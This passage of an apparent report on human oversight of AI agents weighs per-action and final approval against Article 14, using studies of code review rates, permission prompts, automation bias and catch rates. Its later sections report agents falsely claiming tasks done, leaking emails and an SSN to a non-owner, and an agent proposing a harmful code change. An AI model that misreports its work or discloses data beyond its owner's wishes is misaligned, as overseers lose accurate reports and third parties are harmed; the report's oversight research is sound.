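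Dhanorkar and colleagues do not list approval of individual tool calls as a separate form of oversight. The developers they interviewed talked most about post hoc review and rarely monitored agents in real time. Most never looked at an agent's reasoning on their own initiative. The researchers suggest that this was partly because the developers assigned small tasks, which agents finished quickly. That reason does not justify relying on the final result when an engineer leaves an agent running overnight.

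The developers reviewed some of the agents' work more carefully than the rest. One read and approved every line of code for large systems, because colleagues relied on that developer to know exactly how the code worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes meant only for demonstrations. Varying the level of review in this way is a sensible use of limited attention, provided nobody later turns a prototype into a product without a proper review.

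Reviewers also took shortcuts. Several treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, even when the agent had written the tests. Others skimmed the agent's summary or checked whether a second agent gave a similar answer. One developer trusted the model when the code used an unfamiliar library.

Twelve of the 17 people interviewed worked at Microsoft, and all were regular users with at least some experience of agents. The researchers expect less experienced people to find oversight harder. The interviews predate the 2026 changes to default permissions, so they cannot show how developers responded to those changes.

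### How much agent code gets a human review?

Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) examined 230 pull requests from agents on GitHub, a website where developers store and share code. Developers had merged them between 7 May and 5 June 2026 into public projects that belonged to an organisation or had at least ten stars, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark. No human reviewer appeared on GitHub for 44.3 per cent of the pull requests.

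The count includes only reviewers other than the author. A developer who reads an agent's code on her own computer and then merges it leaves no review on GitHub, so a person may have read code counted as having "no human reviewer". The sample also excludes private projects, where most companies keep their code, and agents that leave no public trace.

Review rates varied widely by agent. A person had reviewed 87.5 per cent of the merged changes from Cursor but only 33.3 per cent of those from Claude Code. Amplifying's *Autonomy* (2026) reports a later count of 268 pull requests from mid-July to mid-August, of which 54.5 per cent had no human reviewer. The review rate rose for Claude Code and fell for Cursor. The samples are small and the sets of agents differ slightly, so the two counts do not establish a trend.

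A much larger study, *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026), found even fewer reviews. It analysed 33,596 agent pull requests, merged or not, from projects with at least 100 stars. About 61 per cent had no recorded review, and AI systems alone reviewed most of the rest. People helped review about 16 per cent of all the pull requests.

Perhaps little of this is specific to agents. In projects that had pull requests from both agents and people, people took part in reviewing about 30 per cent of the agents' changes and 31 per cent of those made by people. But about a quarter of human comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI system, such as a request to fix an error, compared with under 2 per cent on people's work. The person giving such an instruction may have read the change carefully, or may only be passing on a failed test.

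*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports a manual inspection of 364 merged pull requests by agents. Of these, 79.1 per cent showed no feedback to the agent and no corrections by a reviewer, while 15.4 per cent showed human feedback or corrections. The 79.1 per cent figure cannot measure how carefully reviewers looked, because some may have read good code and had nothing to add.

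There is also evidence that reviewers can be stricter with agents. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compared how the same maintainers, the people who run a project, treated pull requests from agents and from humans. Someone other than the author reviewed or commented on 89 per cent of the agents' changes and 95 per cent of the humans', but approved only 35 per cent of the agents' changes, compared with 53 per cent of the humans'.

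Without that approval, maintainers merged 12 per cent of agents' pull requests but 61 per cent of people's, usually their own. The agents' pull requests came almost entirely from one product, Devin, but the result shows that a project can let trusted people merge their own work while requiring someone to approve an agent's.

### Review under a productivity target

Private companies are harder to study, but *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) draws on the records of a medium-sized software firm. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the firm attributed about 90 per cent of its pull requests to AI.

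The firm neared its target after ten months. Monthly pull requests had grown to 3.1 times their early-2025 level and the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to check. The firm handled the extra work mainly by adding automated reviews.

| Share of pull requests | Earlier in the study | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
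| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| A human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. At least by this measure, people kept reviewing carefully, but the amount of code grew much faster than the amount of detailed feedback they gave.

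This could happen without anyone deciding that human review mattered less. The target was based on the number of merged pull requests, so the official measure reflected the faster output but not the change in who checked it. He and colleagues recommend that companies also set targets for the coverage and depth of review, and decide in advance which changes can go ahead without human review.

The available measures of quality did not worsen. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to fix bugs after merging AI-written code than to add features. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But these measures can miss security flaws and code that is hard to maintain, and the researchers do not rule out either problem.

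After adjusting for size, AI-written changes also took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to merging than other changes by the same author in the same month. Reviewers who did look at them seem to have taken some care. The firm did not limit spending on AI tools and had many new projects, so its experience may not be typical.

### How much is known outside software?

There is little evidence from hiring, lending, insurance, health care and public administration, where Article 14 is more likely to apply. Software development accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's February sample, while business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each accounted for a few per cent at most.

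The sample included some sensitive work. One group of tool calls retrieved patients' medical records at users' request, and another carried out cryptocurrency trades with little apparent human direction. Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real or simulated. The examples also do not show whether a doctor checked the right patient's record or a trader had approved the strategy.

A company's industry can also be a misleading guide to what its agents do. Garner Health works in health care, and all 550 of its employees have access to Claude Code, but Vorwerck's account covers software development and office tasks, not how people review treatment decisions. X0PA's checkpoints show where recruiters are involved in one hiring product's process, but not how often they disagree with the product.

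The habits of software engineers may not carry over to these fields. Anthropic notes that people can test code and compare versions before releasing it, but checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take much more effort. It expects that this could slow the growth of trust in agents there. In hiring, nothing like a failed software test alerts a reviewer when an agent rejects a good candidate.

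## How often do reviewers catch an agent's mistakes?

In recent experiments, people who reviewed an AI agent's work caught between about one in seven and two in three of its mistakes. The lowest rate comes from the largest experiment, in which Anthropic tested how people respond to permission prompts. Studies in which people reviewed finished work were much smaller and found higher catch rates, but reviewers still accepted many wrong results, often confidently.

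### A dangerous command in every session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study and published the results in August 2026. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

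The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 per cent. The automated check in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people stopped six that the check allowed. The other two numbers in this table were calculated from the totals.

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
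|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

In this experiment, adding a person as a backup to the automated check would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. People stopped six of the 116 commands that the check let through, or about 5 per cent, which is a lower rate than for the commands it stopped. Six is too few for a precise estimate, but the result suggests that people and software had trouble with some of the same commands.

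People also did worse as sessions went on. They stopped about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed the same. Fatigue or habit could explain the decline. People who approve everything without reading may also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, in which case the late prompts went to a less careful group. Anthropic does not say how it chose when to show the dangerous command.

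### What the 13.6 per cent applies to

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to read a command before approving it than a developer whose own database is at risk. But they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. It is unclear which effect is larger.

Anthropic used the result to justify making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in a large gap. Its announcement describes the commands as clearly dangerous but gives no examples. An automated check can recognise such commands more easily than actions whose danger depends on what the user wanted.

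The check did somewhat worse in an earlier test with that second kind of action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user intended. The check missed 17 per cent of them, or about nine. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" a set of code changes has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. An attentive user has an advantage here because they know what their own instruction meant. Anthropic called auto mode "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" on high-stakes infrastructure.

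The day after the August announcement, the software developer Simon Willison accepted on his blog that auto mode is safer than constantly asking people to approve actions, but noted that it still let through 11 per cent of the dangerous commands. He wanted more independent confirmation of another claim in the announcement, that none of 720 attempts to hijack Claude with instructions hidden in other content had succeeded.

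The August figures also don't show how often the check blocked harmless commands. A check that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command but would also stop the agent from doing any useful work. In the earlier test, auto mode blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's employees, so it probably did not reach 89 per cent by blocking nearly everything. Anthropic has since changed the check and gives no comparable figure for the 1,053 testers.

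The experiment measured per-action approval, so its 13.6 per cent figure is not an estimate for final approval. Someone who reviews finished work makes one decision instead of dozens, can spend longer on it and can compare the result with the instruction. But they may never see the dangerous command, particularly if the result looks normal.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Assessing a reviewer requires knowing how often they reject sound work as well as how often they catch mistakes. Langer, Baum and Schlicker's *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (2024) analyses oversight using signal detection theory, which describes how people pick out a signal from similar-looking noise. For a reviewer, the signal is a faulty item. Rejecting a faulty item is a hit and accepting it is a miss. Rejecting a sound item is a false alarm and accepting it is a correct rejection, because the reviewer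 has correctly rejected the idea that something is wrong.

Signal detection theory separates two reasons a reviewer might miss faults. One is low *sensitivity*, meaning the reviewer has trouble telling faulty items from sound ones. The other is a high *response criterion*, meaning the reviewer needs strong evidence before rejecting anything. Training or a better display may improve sensitivity. A warning to be careful may only lower the criterion, so the reviewer catches more faults but also rejects more sound work.

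The best criterion depends on how common faults are and what each kind of error costs, as *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains. If correct decisions cost nothing, the formula is:

β = (1 − p) / p × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

Here p is the share of faulty items. The reviewer should reject an item if the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a faulty item as from a sound one.

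Suppose a false alarm costs one minute and a miss costs 100 minutes of repairs. Suppose also that the reviewer's sensitivity is 2, meaning that faulty and sound items differ on average by two standard deviations in how suspicious they look. In the standard model, where suspicion follows a bell curve for both kinds of item, the best possible decisions give these rates:

| Share of items that are faulty | Best criterion (β) | Faults caught | Sound items rejected |
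|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.09 | 99% | 58% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.99 | 84% | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.99 | 44% | 1.6% |

The reviewer's ability is the same in every row. As faults become rarer, it makes sense to reject fewer items, so a larger share of the faults gets through. A low catch rate for rare faults therefore does not prove that a reviewer is lazy. If each miss wasted 10,000 minutes, the reviewer should catch 98 per cent of faults even when only 1 item in 1,000 is faulty, but would then also reject 56 per cent of the sound items, and few people would use an agent under those conditions.

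Real people also miss more targets and raise fewer false alarms when targets are rarer. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports this result in two studies where people searched for a target that was common for some of the items and rare for others. In one study, people individually missed more than half of the targets when these made up 10 per cent of the items.

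Pooling several people's judgements reduced most errors in these studies, but it did not help with those rare targets. If each person is more likely than not to miss a fault, a majority vote makes a miss even more likely. A company that adds a second approver would do better to let either one stop the work. Two independent reviewers who each catch 13.6 per cent of faults would together catch about 25 per cent. They would also reject more sound work, and the second reviewer adds less if both tend to miss the same faults.

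### What approval and rejection rates show

Anthropic reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts in Claude Code, having earlier put the figure at 93 per cent. The company says most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but it takes the high rate as a sign that many users approve them by reflex.

The approval rate alone is weak evidence for that. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who rejects every dangerous command and nothing else approves 99.9 per cent. Users who reject 3 per cent reject 30 times as many commands as are dangerous, presumably because some are unhelpful or irrelevant, but they could still approve nearly all of the dangerous ones. Measuring how many dangerous commands users catch requires an experiment with known faults, such as the one with the 1,053 testers.

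Users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval. Anthropic concludes that people scrutinise plans more often than individual commands. This is a reasonable guess, because plans come up less often, use ordinary language and describe what the user asked for, whereas a shell command can be hard to read even for a programmer. The rejection rate also makes it unlikely that most users approve plans without reading them.

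But a plan also gives users more to disagree with than a command does. Suppose each plan involves 16 separate choices, users dislike each choice 3 per cent of the time, and they reject a plan if they dislike any of its choices. They would then reject about 39 per cent of plans (1 − 0.97^16), even if they examined each choice no more closely than they examine a command. Rejecting a plan is also a normal, easy way to change one's mind before the work starts.

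The two rates therefore do not show that people catch more mistakes when they make fewer, clearer decisions. Researchers could test this by hiding the same dangerous step in a plan for some people and in a permission prompt for others.

### The comparison of flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. All came from accounts that had opted in to data use for training and analysis, and Anthropic's safety systems had flagged each session for review. An AI model gave each session two scores from 0 to 10, one for how harmful an action was and one for how explicitly the user had requested it. Deleting rows from a live company database scored 7 for harm, while a fully reversible action, such as overwriting a scratch file, scored 0.

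Among flagged sessions, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained an action that scored at least 7 and that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. The gap remained at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on which sessions the safety systems flag. Suppose people ran 10,000 sessions in each mode, and 24 sessions in each mode contained serious unrequested harm. If the systems flagged 1,000 auto-mode sessions and 381 manual ones, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 2.4 and 6.3 per cent, even though the modes were equally safe. That could happen if, for example, the systems flagged many harmless sessions because auto mode had blocked something in them. Anthropic does not report how often it flagged sessions in each mode.

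Users also choose their mode, and Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems, so manual sessions may include more of the work in which an action can reach a score of 7. To separate the effect of the mode from the effect of the work, Anthropic would have to assign modes at random or compare sessions with similar tasks and access.

The comparison shows that manual approval failed to prevent serious harm in some real sessions, but it is much weaker evidence that auto mode would have prevented that harm.

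### Why people follow wrong advice

Signal detection theory treats the reviewer as judging each item independently, but in practice the reviewer has usually seen the machine's answer first. Automation bias can then lead to two kinds of error, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls commission and omission errors. A hiring manager makes a commission error if she follows a low score and rejects a candidate whose application clearly shows the required experience. She makes an omission error if she misses a forged certificate because the agent did not flag it.

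Researchers first described automation bias in aviation, but some of the clearest measurements since then have come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed a new AI product had suggested a rating for each image. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

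When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. All of them could probably have rated most of these images correctly on their own. The suggestions were simulated, so the experiment does not show how often radiologists follow a real product's mistakes.

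Users defer more to an algorithm when its output is hard to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education. Explanations do not reliably help and can increase trust in wrong recommendations. An agent's finished work may be hard to verify because it rests on many steps and sources, and the agent's account of its reasons can make the work seem more reliable than it is.

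### Hiring and lending professionals

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, ran an experiment with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who make the kinds of decision that Article 14 is meant to protect. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

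First, 528 members of the public acted as job applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for work, and played a game in which they decided how much borrowed money to repay. The researchers used the results to train AI models to predict from a few personal details who would perform well. A "generic" model took gender and nationality into account, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. A "fair" model left out both characteristics.

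Each professional then chose between two applicants 12 times. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair model and a third had the generic one. Those with a model saw an overall grade for each applicant and how each characteristic contributed to it. The researchers told users of the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

Without AI, the professionals favoured women. With the fair model this preference disappeared, and with the generic model they discriminated against women and Italians. The fair model did not reduce bias by nationality. The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory model as the fair one.

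They did not follow either model closely. Even when an applicant's grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the problem as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

These professionals used their own judgement and rejected many recommendations, but they did not single out the discriminatory ones. In signal detection terms, they did not distinguish well between good and bad advice. An employer who counted only overrides would not have seen this. A high override rate therefore does not prove effective oversight, any more than a high approval rate proves carelessness.

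The professionals in the experiment had little reason to look for discrimination. Their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had performed, and most would have earned more by following either model. A reviewer with an explicit duty to find unfair results might do better. In interviews and workshops afterwards, though, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the model. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the work, recommends such guidance and suggests giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

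### Reviews of finished agent work

The professionals in that experiment used a model's advice to choose between applicants, rather than approving work an agent had completed. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to final approval. In that study, 36 people each received six short programming tasks, and a coding agent wrote the code.

The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In two others, it contained an error that made the automatic checks fail. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, meaning that the code passed the checks but violated a requirement. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Before handing in the code, participants could read it, change it, run it with their own examples and question the agent.

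They found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39 per cent. In one task, the code had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. The example supplied with the task did not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund did, because the balance should have been zero.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the compulsory checks. In 23 cases the extra checking was generic, such as asking the agent to "check" its code. In 35 cases participants obtained evidence that could have revealed the defect. They did not realise what the evidence meant in five of these, recognised the defect but failed to fix it in four, and fixed it in the other 26. They fixed two more defects in other ways.

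A record of activity would therefore be weak evidence that the review worked. The reviewers' own confidence would not have helped much either, since they rated it at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 per cent of the cases where they missed a defect. Time spent on the task was a better guide. Reviewers averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they did not, although some of the difference may be time spent on the repair.

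Programming skill also mattered. Beginners resolved 17 per cent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. These results suggest that a company should choose reviewers who could do the work themselves, though the beginner group had only six people and the advanced group only seven.

Participants caught more mistakes once they had a reason to be suspicious. Their success rate rose from 28 per cent in the first three tasks to 51 per cent in the last three, which they did after seeing their first results. One participant said those results made them suspect a trap. Practice may also have contributed.

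A visible failure seemed to help participants resolve silent defects, but only briefly. They resolved 12 of 24 defects that came immediately after a task with failed checks, but one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. If it holds, a reviewer who catches an agent's mistake may become less alert after the next good result.

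Success rates ranged from 8 to 75 per cent depending on the task, so no single percentage can describe how well people review code in general. The 39 per cent figure may be too high for everyday work, because two-thirds of the tasks contained an error. On the other hand, developers usually know their own projects better than these participants knew the exercises.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* studied people who return to a finished task and must decide whether the agent's answer is correct. In its first study, an agent had to compare the cost of annual passes and daily tickets for a family visiting an aquarium. In six cases the agent estimated a price it could not find. Only three participants noticed, and none of the three reached the correct answer.

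The second study in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, with 12 participants, tested three ways of summarising an agent's work. Participants recognised 39 per cent of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 per cent with a written summary linked to evidence, and 65 per cent with a list of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between the three formats, which may explain part of the gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable, but an agent can follow a reasonable process and still copy the wrong number.

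In the third study, another 12 people used either the agent's ordinary record or a new display that linked requirements and assumptions to the evidence. Overall accuracy was 73 per cent with the ordinary record and 77 per cent with the new display, too small a difference to be meaningful. The reported averages imply that reviewers recognised 13 of 24 wrong answers with each, and that the improvement came entirely from accepting two more correct answers. When people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 3.6 out of 7 with the ordinary record and 4.8 with the new display, so reviewers' confidence would have been a misleading measure of the display's success.

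### Approving each step or the finished task

People in these studies caught subtle mistakes in finished work more often than Anthropic's testers caught clearly dangerous commands. The comparison is rough because the participants, tasks and faults differed. One plausible reason is that people reviewing finished work knew their job was to judge it and had minutes to do so, whereas a permission prompt interrupts someone who wants to get on with something else.

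A worked example shows how much final approval has to catch to match per-action approval. Assume that one step in 1,000 is dangerous, that steps are independent of each other and that a task takes 100 steps. The probability that a task contains at least one dangerous step is:

1 − 0.999^100 = 9.5 per cent

If a person reviews every step and stops 13.6 per cent of the dangerous ones, 0.864 dangerous steps in 1,000 still get through, and the probability that a task is affected falls to 8.3 per cent. A final reviewer who saw no individual steps but stopped 13 per cent of the affected tasks before release would achieve the same reduction. The table gives results for other catch rates.

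| Arrangement | Tasks in which a dangerous step gets through |
|---|---|
| No review | 9.5% |
| A person approves each step and stops 13.6% of dangerous ones | 8.3% |
| A person reviews the finished task and stops 13% of affected tasks | 8.3% |
| A person reviews the finished task and stops 39% of affected tasks | 5.8% |
| An automated check stops 89% of dangerous steps | 1.1% |

The 39 per cent comes from the programming study and may not apply to dangerous steps. It shows only that final approval does not need to be very good to beat inattentive per-action approval. Careful per-action approval is much harder to match. If the person approving each action stopped 90 per cent of dangerous steps, a final reviewer would have to stop about 90 per cent of the affected tasks to do as well.

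Final approval could also make better use of the same time. Reviewing 100 prompts at six seconds each takes ten minutes, which may be enough to check a short piece of finished work properly. The final reviewer also sees faults more often, in about one task in ten instead of one step in 1,000, which should help because people miss more faults when they are rare. But a fault may be harder to find among the results of 100 steps.

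The assumption that steps are independent is probably wrong for many agents. One misunderstanding can cause several dangerous steps in a row, as when an agent mistakes a live database for a test copy and makes a series of changes to it. The same total number of dangerous steps would then affect fewer tasks but do more harm in each. A person who approved each step would have several chances to notice the mistake, but might well accept the later changes after accepting the first.

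The example also assumes that the dangerous step leaves a visible trace in the finished work and has not taken effect before the review. If an agent copies a customer list to an outside website and then delivers a flawless sales report, a reviewer who sees only the report has almost no chance of catching the leak.

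## What can a person still see and undo when the task is finished?

A reviewer who overlooks an error on the screen might catch it with more time, better training or a clearer display, but none of these would help with the leaked customer list. Even a careful reviewer can't judge what the agent's output doesn't show, assess options the agent left out, or prevent effects that happened before the review.

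### The agent's own account

After a long task, the reviewer usually gets a result and a summary written by the agent. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes several agents that reported a task as complete when it was not. In the study, 20 AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make a handful of agents misbehave. The agents ran continuously on their own virtual machines, with email accounts, access to a chat server and permission to run commands.

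One researcher emailed an agent a made-up password to keep secret and later asked it to delete the message. The agent had no tool for deleting email, so it suggested resetting the whole email account, and the researcher agreed. It then wiped the email setup on its own machine and claimed that the secret was gone. But the agent's owner found the message still in the mailbox on the email provider's website.

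The owner found the error by checking the mailbox. Rereading the agent's claim would probably not have revealed it. In another case in the study, agents turned short requests into background programs with no end point and reported success. Anyone who relied on those reports would not have known the programs were still running.

Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures exist and did not measure how often they happen. Their agents also ran on early software that often broke down. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) measured how often they happen with coding agents in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They compared 435 work reports from real sessions with the records of what the agents had done, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37 per cent). An unsupported claim may still be true, so the 37 per cent is not the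 share of reports that misled someone.

Yang and colleagues also collected 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. In 69 per cent of these, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". It had uploaded the work to the wrong copy of the project, so the pull request the user was waiting for had not changed. Another agent reported that a fix was live and healthy, but the health check had examined the previous version. The tests and the health check were real, which made the false claims more convincing.

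A report can also be accurate but omit something the reviewer needs. For *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026), Xu, Zhang and colleagues wrote 4,799 questions about what had happened in 37 coding tasks, such as which attempts had failed and which risks remained. They then had AI models answer them from different material.

| What the reader could see | Average score |
|---|---|
| The user's instructions and the agent's reports | 52.0% |
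| Everything displayed in the terminal, the window where the agent works | 73.6% |
| The full record of the agent's work | 92.7% |

The terminal text was almost four times as long as the reports, and its readers still missed about a quarter of the answers. Agents that were asked the questions directly scored 93.6 per cent, so a reviewer could have got most of the missing information by asking. But the reviewer has to know there is something to ask about. In one task, the agent found that changing a password could, in certain setups, cause a server error on the user's other devices. Its progress reports did not explain this risk, so a reviewer had no reason to ask about it.

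The readers in this study were AI models, and people might learn more or less from the same reports. Xu and colleagues did not choose the 37 tasks at random, and some of the questions concerned details that no supervisor would need. However, the gap between the reports and the full record was still 36 points for questions that two AI models both considered relevant to supervision.

### Passing tests as a substitute for reading code

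Developers often check an agent's code by running tests instead of reading it. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that test results are easier to review than the code. Another argued that nobody would need to look at the code if people took full responsibility for the tests and could guarantee that these captured everything the product's designer wanted.

A test runs the program on a particular input and compares the outcome with the expected one, so it gives more direct evidence than the agent's summary. But *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that a finite set of tests checks only part of what a program is supposed to do. What a pass proves depends on which behaviour the tests cover, whether the expected outcomes are right, and the environment the tests run in.

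Gaps in test coverage are common. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) examined 893 runs in which an agent's code had passed a test that the agent chose to run. The researchers then ran hidden tests on the code. It failed them in 28 per cent of runs where the agent had run the file or module to which the hidden tests belonged, and in 40 per cent of runs where the agent had run only other tests from the project or only a script of its own. All the runs used one model, Qwen3.6-27B, so the percentages may differ for other models.

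Even the tests that researchers use to grade agents can be too lenient. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a study in which stricter tests rejected 19.7 per cent of the solutions that had previously passed. The best score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 per cent.

The test environment can also hide a fault. In one case that Yang and colleagues collected, an agent rebuilt a plugin that had been freezing at startup and tested it with a stand-in for the real program. The test passed in 19 milliseconds. The agent told the user that the plugin should now start normally, but it froze again as soon as the user tried it.

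Expected outcomes are a particular problem if the agent writes the tests itself, because it can build the same misunderstanding into both the code and the tests, and the faulty code then passes.

Tests can't check for a rule that nobody has written down. *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* (2026) describes code that follows the instructions and passes every available test but violates a rule known only to experts in the field. Suppose an agent adds a faster refund option to an online shop. The shop's accountants send refunds only to the card used for the purchase, but this rule appears nowhere in the project. The agent's code might let customers choose any card and still pass every test. An accountant might spot the problem at once, but a developer might read every line and miss it because the code follows the instructions.

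### What the agent left out

A manager who approves an agent's shortlist of 20 from 400 applications sees the results of 5 per cent of the agent's decisions. If the agent misread five strong applications and rejected them, she could interview all 20 people on the list, phone their referees and confirm that each is qualified without finding any of the five mistakes. Checking the shortlist more carefully can improve it, but provides almost no evidence about the applicants who were rejected.

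The same problem affects agents that do research. Nannini and colleagues describe agents that search the web and internal databases, retrieve documents and summarise them. A reviewer can check the summary against every source it cites and still not know whether a document the agent never opened contradicts them all.

A complete log would only partly solve this, because it records what the agent did and has no entry for a web page the agent never found. The company can find the rejected candidates by comparing the shortlist with the 400 applications it received, but a web search has no equivalent list.

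In software, a pull request shows the lines that the agent changed, so it does not show a necessary change that the agent failed to make. In one case collected by Yang and colleagues, a user wanted dropdown menus on a web page. The agent updated one form and reported "All changes are in place", but the page's separate controls for adding and editing entries still used text boxes. False claims that work was complete or correct throughout were the most common type in the collection, making up 110 of the 339 cases.

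People can notice an omission if they know from elsewhere what should be there. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed does spot checks to make sure the agent has not missed important files in its analysis. This works because the developer already knows which files are important. Someone who relies on the agent to identify what is relevant has nothing to compare its selection with.

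### What has already taken effect

Some actions are complete before the reviewer sees anything. Nannini and colleagues describe finance agents that read invoices, check them against purchase orders, route them for approval and trigger payment. If a payment goes to the wrong account and a manager first sees it that evening, the manager can only try to get the money back, and may need help from the bank or the recipient.

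How much a reviewer can repair after the task is finished depends on what the agent did. When the agent in the study by Shapira and colleagues wiped its email setup, its owner reinstalled it by hand, which was tedious, but the messages were still on the provider's server. If the agent had deleted the only copy of something, the owner could not have restored it.

Disclosures are even harder to reverse. In the same study, a researcher who was not the agent's owner persuaded it to hand over a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him, and then the full text of nine. Another agent refused a direct request for a Social Security number that the researchers had planted in an email, but passed it on, together with bank details, when asked for the whole email. A real owner who found out the next day could close the bank account but not take back what the other person had read.

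Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent of tool calls were irreversible. The company could not link the calls into tasks, so the estimate does not show how many tasks contained an irreversible action.

A simple model shows why this matters. If every call has a 0.8 per cent chance of being irreversible, independently of the others, the probability that a task with *n* calls contains at least one irreversible action is:

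1 − 0.992^n

| Tool calls in the task | Chance of at least one irreversible action |
|---|---|
| 10 | 8% |
| 19 | 14% |
| 86 | 50% |
| 300 | 91% |

Tasks of this length are not unusual. In the cases Yang and colleagues studied, just sorting out a disputed report took a median of 19 tool calls and about 86 at the 90th percentile.

Like the earlier calculation for dangerous steps, this one assumes that calls are independent. In practice, irreversible actions are concentrated in certain kinds of work, so the table probably overstates how many tasks they affect. A coding agent that works on a private copy of a project might make thousands of calls without an irreversible one.

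Most irreversible actions are harmless, such as sending a correct email to the right person. But a person who reviews the work only at the end can't prevent a mistaken one, and this limitation affects whether final approval can satisfy Article 14.

### A reviewer who stopped a harmful change

A person who must give final approval can still prevent serious harm. A human maintainer refused to approve a harmful code change that an AI agent had proposed to a real open-source project, according to the 2026 *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models.

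The maintainer was in a much better position to judge the agent's work than many people who approve such work. Maintainers normally know their project's code and purpose, and can judge a proposed change without relying on the agent's description. This maintainer also had not given the agent the task, and so had no deadline or plan that depended on accepting the result.

The change also could not become part of the project until someone approved it, so a refusal was enough to keep it out. A proposed code change contains the exact lines that would be added or removed, so the reviewer can examine the change itself and not just a report about it.

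One refusal doesn't show how often reviewers succeed, and in the experiments described earlier they missed many mistakes. AISI cautions that in several cases during the incident, the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance instead of a reliable technical barrier. The maintainer's refusal applied only to the code change and could not undo anything the agent had already done elsewhere.

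## Does final approval satisfy Article 14?

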